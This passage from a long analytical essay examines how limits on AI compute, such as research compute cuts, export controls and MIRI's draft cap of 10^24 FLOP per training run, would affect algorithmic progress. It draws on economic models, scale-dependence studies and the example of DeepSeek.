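None of these comparisons includes models large enough to support strong conclusions about a frontier model. Some changes may work only at one model size, and the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, expects that some won't scale. The contest also selects for changes that help immediately in a tiny model, so a method that helps only later would never set a record.

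### Why a scale-dependent improvement is hard to spot early

In the hypothetical crossover case, a researcher who tested the new method at several small scales would see it catching up with the old one. The table compares the two methods' reducible loss at equal compute.

| Training compute | New method's reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 22 per cent higher |
| 10^17 FLOP | 14 per cent higher |
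| 10^18 FLOP | 7 per cent higher |
| 10^19 FLOP | About equal |
| 10^20 FLOP | 6 per cent lower |
| 10^23 FLOP | 22 per cent lower |

The gap shrinks from 22 per cent at 10^16 FLOP to 7 per cent at 10^18 FLOP, and the lines, if extended, cross at about 10^19 FLOP.

This works only if the measurements are accurate. Suppose poor tuning can shift the measured gap by 2 per cent in either direction at both 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP. The predicted crossing could then fall anywhere from about 4×10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, a range that is still useful. If the error is 5 per cent, the crossing could fall anywhere from about 10^18 to beyond 10^25 FLOP, and the researcher could not tell whether the method was worth pursuing.

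Errors of 5 per cent are easy to make. When Gundlach and colleagues removed one inherited setting from a small LSTM, its reducible loss fell by about 13 per cent. A new method is also more likely to be badly tuned than an old one, because researchers have had years to find good settings for the old one. When testing a new optimizer, Prime Intellect's agents did not always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate first, and they dropped some ideas that may have deserved a longer trial.

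Forethought argues that if a method's gain grows with scale, larger experiments make the method easier to recognise. The gain can then outweigh mediocre tuning, so researchers need less skill to notice it. In its example, even a terrible version of the transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a good version. By the same reasoning, if researchers could run only small experiments, progress would depend more on their ability to tell a bad idea from a good one that they have tuned badly.

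The transformer beat its rivals in small experiments without that help, and its steeper slope also showed in runs that used little compute. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed both the discovery and the ladder of training runs. Under that cap, researchers might have misjudged how valuable the transformer would become, but they are unlikely to have missed it.

The transformer may be an unrepresentative example, though. It is well known because it worked well in the experiments that researchers could run in 2017. If another method had lost to the LSTM at every scale they could reach, they would probably have abandoned it, and it would not appear in Barnett's catalogue or any other history of progress. We therefore can't tell from the known cases how many such methods exist.

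## How much does research slow when total compute is limited?

A research compute limit would leave a company with the same researchers but fewer experiments for them to run. Economists approach this kind of problem by treating compute and labour as two inputs that together produce research effort, which then produces better algorithms. The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas formula

R = K^a · L^(1−a)

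Here R is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is researchers' labour, and a sets how much compute matters. If a is 0.5, a laboratory with 100 units of compute and 100 researchers has a research effort of 100. Cutting its compute to 20 units reduces its research effort to about 45, so research slows by a factor of about 2.2. Hiring 400 more researchers, for a total of 500, would bring research effort back to 100.

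Nobody has directly measured a, the exponent on compute. One forecaster assumes it is about 0.5 and guesses that a company with 5x less compute and the same human staff would make algorithmic progress about 2x more slowly. If AI systems did all the research, the forecaster guesses that progress would be 3.5x slower. The company would then need compute to run its researchers as well as their experiments, so it would have only a fifth as many researchers, though each would work as fast and as well as before. Losing four-fifths of the researchers does less damage than slowing them all down fivefold, because extra workers in parallel add less than faster workers do. Allowing for that raises the overall exponent on compute from 0.5 to 0.75, which gives a slowdown of 3.3x, and the forecaster rounds this up to 3.5x.

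Companies are moving towards the second case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI announcement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A limit on total compute would force a company like this to choose between running AI researchers and running experiments.

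The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, also treats experiment compute as a bottleneck. Its developers assume that 10x more experiment compute gives about 2.5x more research effort, an exponent of 0.4. A fivefold cut would then slow research by 1.9x. This is close to the forecaster's 2x, but the two estimates aren't independent, because the developers based theirs on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, and the forecaster checked the 2x guess against earlier survey results from the same project. Both estimates therefore reflect what people in the field expect, and those people could all be wrong in the same direction.

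### A cut does less lasting damage than a freeze

These guesses describe how much research slows at first. The later effect depends on whether compute can start growing again. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so companies need ever more research effort to maintain the same rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate a model of this kind with algorithmic efficiency, researcher numbers and experiment compute all growing about 3x a year. In that model, permanently doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency.

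Suppose a company loses four-fifths of its compute, and its compute then goes back to growing 3x a year. If compute and labour count equally, its research effort stays 2.2x below the old path. Its algorithms end up 2.2x less efficient than they would have been, which is a delay of about nine months when algorithms normally improve 3x a year. If its compute instead stays at today's level while its staff keeps growing, research effort grows by only 1.7x a year. Algorithmic progress eventually slows to the same rate, and the lag increases every year. The equal weighting is only an illustration, because companies don't publish how much of their research budgets they spend on compute and how much on labour.

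A fixed legal limit would stop compute from growing and might also reduce it at the start. The effect could depend on when the limit begins. In one run of the AI Futures model, using one developer's settings, AI fully automates coding work in 2030. Stopping growth in experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 would delay this to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 would cause a delay of only about a year, because most of the necessary compute would already be in place.

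A limit on total compute also reduces the compute available for final training runs. In a modified version of the model, capabilities improved about 6x more slowly when a company's total research and training compute was cut tenfold and held there than when it was frozen at its original level, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5x to 8x. The slowdown would be close to 10x if better algorithms were very hard to find. If they were easy to find, it would be closer to the slowdown in research alone, because new algorithms could make up for most of the missing training compute.

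### Can researchers replace compute?

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that a laboratory can always make up for lost compute with enough extra labour. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with a σ of 1 will use about 10 per cent more compute per researcher, while one with a σ of 2 will use about 20 per cent more. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can help. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

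Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. The general formula is

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where γ is the weight on compute. The table uses it to calculate the effect of cutting compute with labour fixed, and the effect of adding unlimited labour with compute fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown with 5x less compute | Slowdown with 100x less compute | Greatest speed-up from unlimited labour |
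|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.8x | 2.8x | No limit |
| 1 | 2.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.4x | 17x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 3x | 50x | 2x |
| 0 | 5x | 100x | None |

For a fivefold cut in compute, σ makes fairly little difference unless it is near zero. The guess of a 2x slowdown is therefore more sensitive to the weight on compute. With a σ of 1, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the slowdown to about 3x. But σ matters a great deal for a hundredfold cut, and for whether a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

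Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. If the companies chose the cheapest mix of inputs, how strongly they responded to the price change gives σ.

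Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. In a second version, they assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for its largest runs. Compute became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and near-frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

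Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies chose that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. They call the findings on σ inconclusive.

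The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently reduces it to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. Whitfill and Wu describe this last result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

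Under the second version, how much a legal limit slows research depends on whether companies also shrink their largest training runs. If a company cuts its compute for experiments to a fifth but keeps its largest runs the same size, it can run only a fifth as many near-frontier experiments, and its research slows fivefold. If it also makes its largest runs five times smaller, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and its research doesn't slow. A general limit would probably force companies to shrink both. They would then be improving methods for smaller models and would miss the gains that appear only in larger ones.

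### Reasons to doubt a strong bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether AI researchers could greatly speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. Sceptics often answer with estimates of σ from other industries. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing would mean that even unlimited labour could speed up progress only about 6x. Tom Davidson, the note's author, thinks this ceiling is implausibly low for AI research.

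His main reason is that researchers can get more out of each unit of compute. They can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design them better and choose better ideas to test. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers told interviewers much the same thing. They thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, even though experiments would still take time to run. They stressed their uncertainty about this estimate.

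The quality of researchers matters as well as their number. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be 6x faster if every employee were as good as the best one. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, so they don't include the effect of having better ones.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Davidson points out that the world's capacity to run near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If only those experiments mattered, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

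Davidson also doubts that the formula applies to such large changes. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many powers of ten. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 for AI research, so the shortage of compute would seriously constrain research only after labour had grown by several powers of ten.

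A critic on LessWrong objected that calculations like these assume compute and labour are balanced today. If one slow researcher had all of a modern laboratory's compute, the same formula, starting from that researcher's pace, would predict that adding billions of brilliant colleagues would make the work only a few times faster, which is absurd. Compute has grown faster than research staff, so today's companies may already be short of labour relative to compute. If so, a moderate cut in compute would slow research by less than the table's estimates.

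### The reply from scale-dependent gains

Davidson's argument about the past decade relies on the assumption that measured algorithmic progress reflects what researchers discovered. If the gains depend on scale, some of that progress came from using known methods in larger runs. The measured rate could then have stayed high even if a shortage of near-frontier experiments had made new discoveries rarer. This possibility weakens the steady trend as evidence against a compute bottleneck.

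*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a different reply, arguing that what counts as a small experiment has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading laboratory but uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal which methods will work at the frontier, so progress without near-frontier experiments doesn't show that researchers could manage with much less compute. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and has said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

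Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme mathematical example of the training bottleneck:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise C only until A reaches T. If a developer stops adding compute, research can therefore raise C to T² but no further. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave this way, since many known improvements help at every scale tested. A milder version of this limit would still make research less valuable when training compute stops growing.

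They also suggest that past gains could be a misleading guide to progress under a compute limit. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs partly because they expected to do them. Under a lasting limit, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as universities with few chips already do. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change.

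Forecasts of the overall outcome differ less than the arguments behind them. After accounting for compute bottlenecks, Davidson puts the chance of algorithms improving 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware at 10 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI's reviewer, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar event at about 15 per cent.

### Could AI researchers make up for a limit?

If better AI systems speed up research enough, progress could accelerate even with compute held constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

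Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times faster with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing. Their calculation leaves out scale dependence, which would make it harder for better algorithms to replace training compute.

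In the closest recent experiment, METR varied how much AI agents could spend on the NanoGPT speedrun. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contestants' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and its returns fall much more slowly than those from the agents' spending. That spending covered both running the agents and running their experiments, so we can't tell which of the two they were short of.

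In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing data and assumptions are too unreliable to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing how much progress they make. This would be expensive, though a company could reduce the cost by varying the number of automated researchers instead of human ones. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

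### Chinese laboratories under export controls

The experience of Chinese labs is the closest thing to a real test of how limited compute affects research. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers have had to work with fewer or weaker chips than their American rivals.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares this with 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek also developed new methods, including GRPO, smaller experts for its mixture-of-experts models, and multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens. Moonshot AI adapted the Muon optimizer for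 large models.

Several of these methods save the resources that the controls made scarce. Compressed attention, for instance, saves memory. This fits the idea that a shortage changes what researchers look for, but we can't infer from it how many other improvements they would have found with more chips.

These companies also had a lot of compute in absolute terms. DeepSeek used about 60 times GPT-2's training compute just on its experiments with smaller experts. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the final V3 run used roughly 4×10^24 FLOP, about 2,000 times GPT-2's training compute. The export controls left DeepSeek with far more compute than a strict research compute limit would allow, so its success is evidence only about moderate shortages.

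Borrowed methods are a more serious problem for the comparison. DeepSeek's models are transformers, an architecture that came from Google, and researchers elsewhere had developed mixture-of-experts models and training with 8-bit numbers. Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun. Much of the saving in chip-hours may therefore come from combining known methods well. Llama 3.1-405B also needed an especially large amount of compute for a comparison model, because it used all its parameters for every token.

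Chinese companies could also learn from the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months, but that it doesn't account for all of China's catching up. A company that does this benefits from experiments and training runs done with other companies' compute. Even if having a tenth of the compute made DeepSeek's own research 2.5x slower, as the AI Futures figure implies, its models might still improve almost as fast as its competitors', as long as it could get most of the methods it needed from them.

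The best-known companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also a biased sample because they attracted attention by doing well. Outsiders would hear little about a company that abandoned a promising idea for lack of chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* predicts that export controls will slow the discovery of methods that need large experiments, while other improvements continue.

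DeepSeek and Moonshot, working under export controls, could draw on ideas and models from companies with plenty of compute. No such companies would exist under a worldwide limit, so the two laboratories' record probably makes research under such a limit look easier than it would be. But a worldwide limit would also give every laboratory the same reason to look for methods that need less compute, and many more researchers would be working on the problem.

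## What would a cap on training runs do to algorithmic progress?

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit on AI training is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI that the United States and China would lead. It would cap the compute used in each training run, though not a laboratory's total, and ban much of the research that would make capped runs more effective. It aims to keep anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely.

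The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap at a level where they don't expect current algorithms to produce dangerous models, with some margin in case algorithms improve.

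Because research would use up that buffer, the draft also restricts research, a step that Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The restriction covers new methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. The draft counts choosing and generating training data as training methods. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest that someone had broken the research ban.

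The main reason for the ban is the estimate from Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year. At that rate, models would keep improving steadily if only compute were capped. Scher and colleagues also fear sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2x, or about two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues take a figure of about 60x from the same study. Finally, someone might develop a kind of AI that needs far less compute than deep learning. Current models learn from far more data than people do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

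### Five years under the ceiling

Suppose the ceiling takes effect today, developers keep training at 10^24 FLOP, and research continues. The table compares the draft's rate of 3x a year with two rates from the September 2026 experiment on old and new training recipes: 1.57x for better recipes and data together, and 1.24x for better recipes alone.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain after five years | Run that a 10^24 FLOP run would then match, using today's methods | Ceiling that would keep performance at today's level | Time until the gain reaches 100x |
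|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 243x | 2.4×10^26 FLOP | 4×10^21 FLOP | 4 years |
| 1.57x | 9.5x | 9.5×10^24 FLOP | 1×10^23 FLOP | 10 years |
| 1.24x | 2.9x | 2.9×10^24 FLOP | 3.4×10^23 FLOP | 21 years |

A 100x gain in algorithmic efficiency would make a capped run as good as a run at roughly the current frontier scale of 10^26 FLOP using today's methods. At 3x a year, this would take about four years. After five years at that rate, the cap would have to fall to 4×10^21 FLOP to keep a capped run's performance at today's level, and the draft doesn't require monitoring for runs that small. At 1.24x a year, five years of research would make a capped run only about as good as one the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

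The two lower rates come from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP and may not hold at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is 100,000 times higher. They also leave out reinforcement learning, and the 1.24x rate assumes that training data stop improving. Progress could also be faster than 3x a year. The benchmark-based estimate of 6x a year would give a gain of nearly 7,800x over five years. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates can change them nearly tenfold.

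The rate also determines how long small clusters stay safe. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If better methods reduced the safe number of chips by 3x a year, it would fall to a single chip in two and a half years. At 1.57x a year this would take about six years, and at 1.24x about thirteen. Scher and colleagues worry that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Scale dependence makes this less urgent, because a small cluster benefits less from a method whose gain grows with compute.

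### Is 3x a year too fast for a fixed budget?

Forethought argues that capping compute would slow algorithmic progress, based on the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. In that version, algorithms became 21,400x more efficient between 2017 and 2025 along the growing compute frontier, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months, but only 155x more efficient with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months.

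The paper's current figures give a similar total for that fixed budget and show how little of it remains without the move to transformers. At 10^18 FLOP, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 62x, while mixture-of-experts models and the smaller changes add another 2.6x. Spread over eight years, 2.6x is about 13 per cent a year, which is slower than any rate in the table. (It excludes better data.)

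Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that banning and monitoring research would be less necessary.

But a cap removes only the part of a gain that appears above it, and the draft's ceiling is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP. Forethought notes that a different fixed budget would give a different doubling time. If the lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted continue to 10^24 FLOP, the transformer's gain there is about 5,700x. Multiplying by 2.6 gives a total of about 15,000x, or 3.3x a year over the same eight years. The extrapolation runs far beyond the experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, it suggests that a developer who already had 10^24 FLOP available in 2017 would have gained about as much from algorithms as developers did while frontier training runs grew.

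That developer's progress would have been very uneven, however, with nearly all of it coming from the switch to transformers and only small improvements afterwards. Progress under a cap would therefore depend heavily on how often researchers find something as important as the transformer. If such discoveries come at random about once a decade, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one in any five years, but one example is far too few to estimate the real frequency.

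Scale dependence therefore weakens one of MIRI's reasons for restricting research, because steady progress at 3x a year becomes less likely once budgets stop growing. It strengthens another, because a new architecture could improve efficiency by far more than 7.2x at 10^24 FLOP, and regulators would have little warning.

Past progress at a fixed budget may also be a poor guide to future progress. Forethought imagines improvements in separate pools, each of which opens when training budgets reach a certain size. The pool that opened at 10^24 FLOP could hold more or fewer improvements than the one that opened at 10^18. Developers have already trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP, so they have probably found some of the easier improvements at that scale. This is a reason to expect slower progress under the cap, but nobody knows how many improvements remain.

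### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Four of the sources draw conclusions about compute limits. They seem to disagree, but they measure different things and have different limits in mind.

| Source | What it measures | Type of limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | How much compute new methods save as training runs grow | Any limit on growth in compute, whether from energy, chip supply or law | It may substantially slow algorithmic progress |
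| Barnett | How much compute researchers used to develop each method | A cap on total research compute or on chips | A cap alone is unlikely to slow progress dramatically |
| *Rethinking LLM Advancement* | Whether methods that help large models also help small ones | Restrictions on hardware | Progress slows but doesn't stop |
| Forethought | How fast the compute needed falls when budgets stay fixed | A cap on each run | The cap works for longer than the 3x rate implies |

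Barnett, who also helped draft the MIRI agreement, asks which methods researchers could have developed under a compute cap, while Gundlach and colleagues ask how much those methods would have helped. Both can be right about the transformer, since researchers could have discovered it under a low cap but missed most of its benefit.

By Barnett's measure, a cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run would do little to hinder discovery, since all the experiments for the median 2024 method in his catalogue took about an eighth of that in total. Gundlach and colleagues don't say how low a cap would have to be to slow progress substantially. They find that algorithmic gains have grown with compute, so any cap low enough to restrict training runs would prevent some of that growth. How much depends on whether future methods resemble the transformer, whose gains depend on scale, or the many small changes whose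 gains barely do.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tie progress more closely to compute. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. In their model, spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast.

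Whitfill and colleagues assume that better software can't set off runaway progress by itself. Their model also relies on steady growth in both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, a pattern that would fit many other explanations. They describe their experimental evidence as limited. They also model a general slowdown in compute, whereas under a cap on training runs companies could keep buying chips and running more experiments.

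### Holding back algorithms while compute grows

Forethought's argument also covers the opposite policy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Training compute would keep growing under this plan, although Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as slowing everything down. According to Forethought, the largest runs would increase from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Companies would have to make their research ideas public, which would give them less reason to look for improvements that they couldn't keep from rivals.

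Forethought thinks it would be hard to keep people from finding new algorithms under these conditions. Larger budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to recognise, and may also allow methods to work that do nothing useful at today's scale. Forethought compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet lets people do many calculations that no other primate can.

Suppose a new method gives a 3x gain at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^32 FLOP, the gain would be about 280x if it grew as fast as the transformer's, but about 12x if it grew only as fast as the mixture-of-experts gain in Ant Group's experiments. Researchers could hardly miss a 280x gain, but they might still overlook or underestimate a 12x gain.

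Researchers found the transformer without large runs, so the argument that a cap would slow algorithmic progress applies mainly to methods that show no benefit in small experiments. A regulator who controlled the large clusters could also limit which experiments developers ran on them.

If a discovery did get through, it would matter more under Plan A than under a cap. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that an easy breakthrough has much more effect when algorithms have been held back and compute has kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a similar concern about the deal breaking down. By its account, the plan pauses software progress from about 2030, while total compute grows about 100x by 2033 and another 100x by 2040. If research restarted in 2040, developers would have about 10,000 times as much compute as when it stopped.

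Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithmic research continue, and guesses that this could often gain a delay of 15 to 30 years. Over 15 years, algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 25 at 1.24x a year, about 870 at 1.57x, and 14 million at 3x. A delay that long is plausible at the lowest rate but hard to believe at the highest.

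One critic in the same discussion expects researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, however tightly governments control large clusters. Someone replied that this is less likely because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That share is close to the 88 per cent from Gundlach and colleagues, but their figure describes past gains, not the probability that the next important method will need a lot of compute.

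### What researchers could still do under a run cap

A cap on training runs doesn't limit a company's total compute for experiments, and it might speed up some research. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. A cap would then let companies run more useful experiments, because the largest runs would stop growing while companies kept adding chips. Under that assumption, researchers might find methods for runs of 10^24 FLOP faster than they do now.

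The draft agreement would partly prevent this, even without its research ban. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Prime Intellect's automated search for a better speedrun optimizer used about 2×10^22 FLOP over roughly 10,000 small runs. If inspectors counted a search like that as one run, it would need approval. But a developer could describe the same work as thousands of separate experiments, and the draft has no rule for telling the two apart.

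Developers could also keep improving models trained before the agreement. The draft allows further training of up to 10^23 FLOP on such a model, or about 70,000 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Developers used more than 10^24 FLOP to train dozens of these models originally. Reinforcement learning tends to work better on larger models, so new methods for it could make an old model better than anything developers could train from scratch under the ceiling.

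Better ways of using a finished model could also raise its performance. The draft treaty's definition of training methods excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test. They would have the treaty's technical body test models and watch for progress that the ban failed to prevent. In an emergency, the body's director could change the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from the executive council, which would initially include only the United States and China.

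AI systems that do research are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI could substantially automate AI development, it might find efficient algorithms quickly enough to make up for limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. In August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to make this an immediate concern. That assumption is less safe now that OpenAI devotes much more of its research compute to running AI coding systems.

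#### Would researchers find methods that suit smaller runs?

In the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one commenter argues that sudden architectural improvements that work with much less compute than frontier models use have been rare. The commenter would worry more given a reason to expect much more effort to go into finding them.

A run cap might give companies that reason, because they would still have their researchers and chips but could no longer improve their models by training larger ones. The past rate was low partly because larger runs were the easiest way to make progress. But universities have long had few chips and a strong reason to look for such methods, so the low rate is still some evidence that the methods are hard to find.

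A training run at the MIRI ceiling would use about 500 times as much compute as GPT-2, enough for transformers and mixture-of-experts models to show large gains, so researchers wouldn't need methods for tiny models. At a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP, researchers would have to give up far more of the methods that have worked in the past. The argument that research would adapt is therefore stronger for the MIRI ceiling than for a much lower one. But a successful ban on research would remove much of the opportunity to adapt, which is one reason the draft includes it.

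### What happens when the cap ends

Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until researchers had spent years showing they could make AI systems reliably safe and other conditions were met. They accept that the agreement might fail before then. Either way, the effect of ending the cap would depend on what researchers had learned while it was in force.

Forethought points out that delaying a discovery can make it more valuable. A method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain if found later and used with more compute. For the same reason, methods found under a cap could become more valuable once developers were free to train larger models.

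Suppose training runs are capped at 10^24 FLOP, and researchers find a method that is worth 3x as much compute at that scale, with a gain that grows with scale as fast as the transformer's. If the cap then rises to 10^27 FLOP, the gain grows to about 29x. Developers can use 1,000x as much compute, but the model improves as much as it would have with about 9,600x as much compute under the old method. The cap would therefore have delayed much of the method's benefit, and developers would get the delayed benefit all at once when the cap rose.

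Developers could prepare for larger runs by training models of increasing size up to the cap and measuring how the gain grows with scale. If the trend continued, they would know roughly what to expect from a larger run and could start one without much further research. But they would still have to discover any methods that help only above 10^24 FLOP, so some of the delay would outlast the cap.

The supply of chips would also affect how fast developers could start larger runs. The draft allows chip production to continue, which Scher and colleagues recognise would make it easier for a country to break the agreement and train a dangerous model before others could respond. The executive council could therefore limit the number of chips made each year. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters. Destroying existing chips and the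 industry that makes them would give more protection, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. But Scher and colleagues think governments can monitor chips well enough to keep the benefits of using them.

If governments capped the size of training runs without restricting research or chip production, the possible rebound would grow every year the cap lasted. Ten years of progress at 1.57x a year would make training at the capped size about 90 times more efficient. Once the cap ended, developers could combine that improvement with all the chips they had acquired during it, and any method whose advantage grows with scale would add to the rebound.
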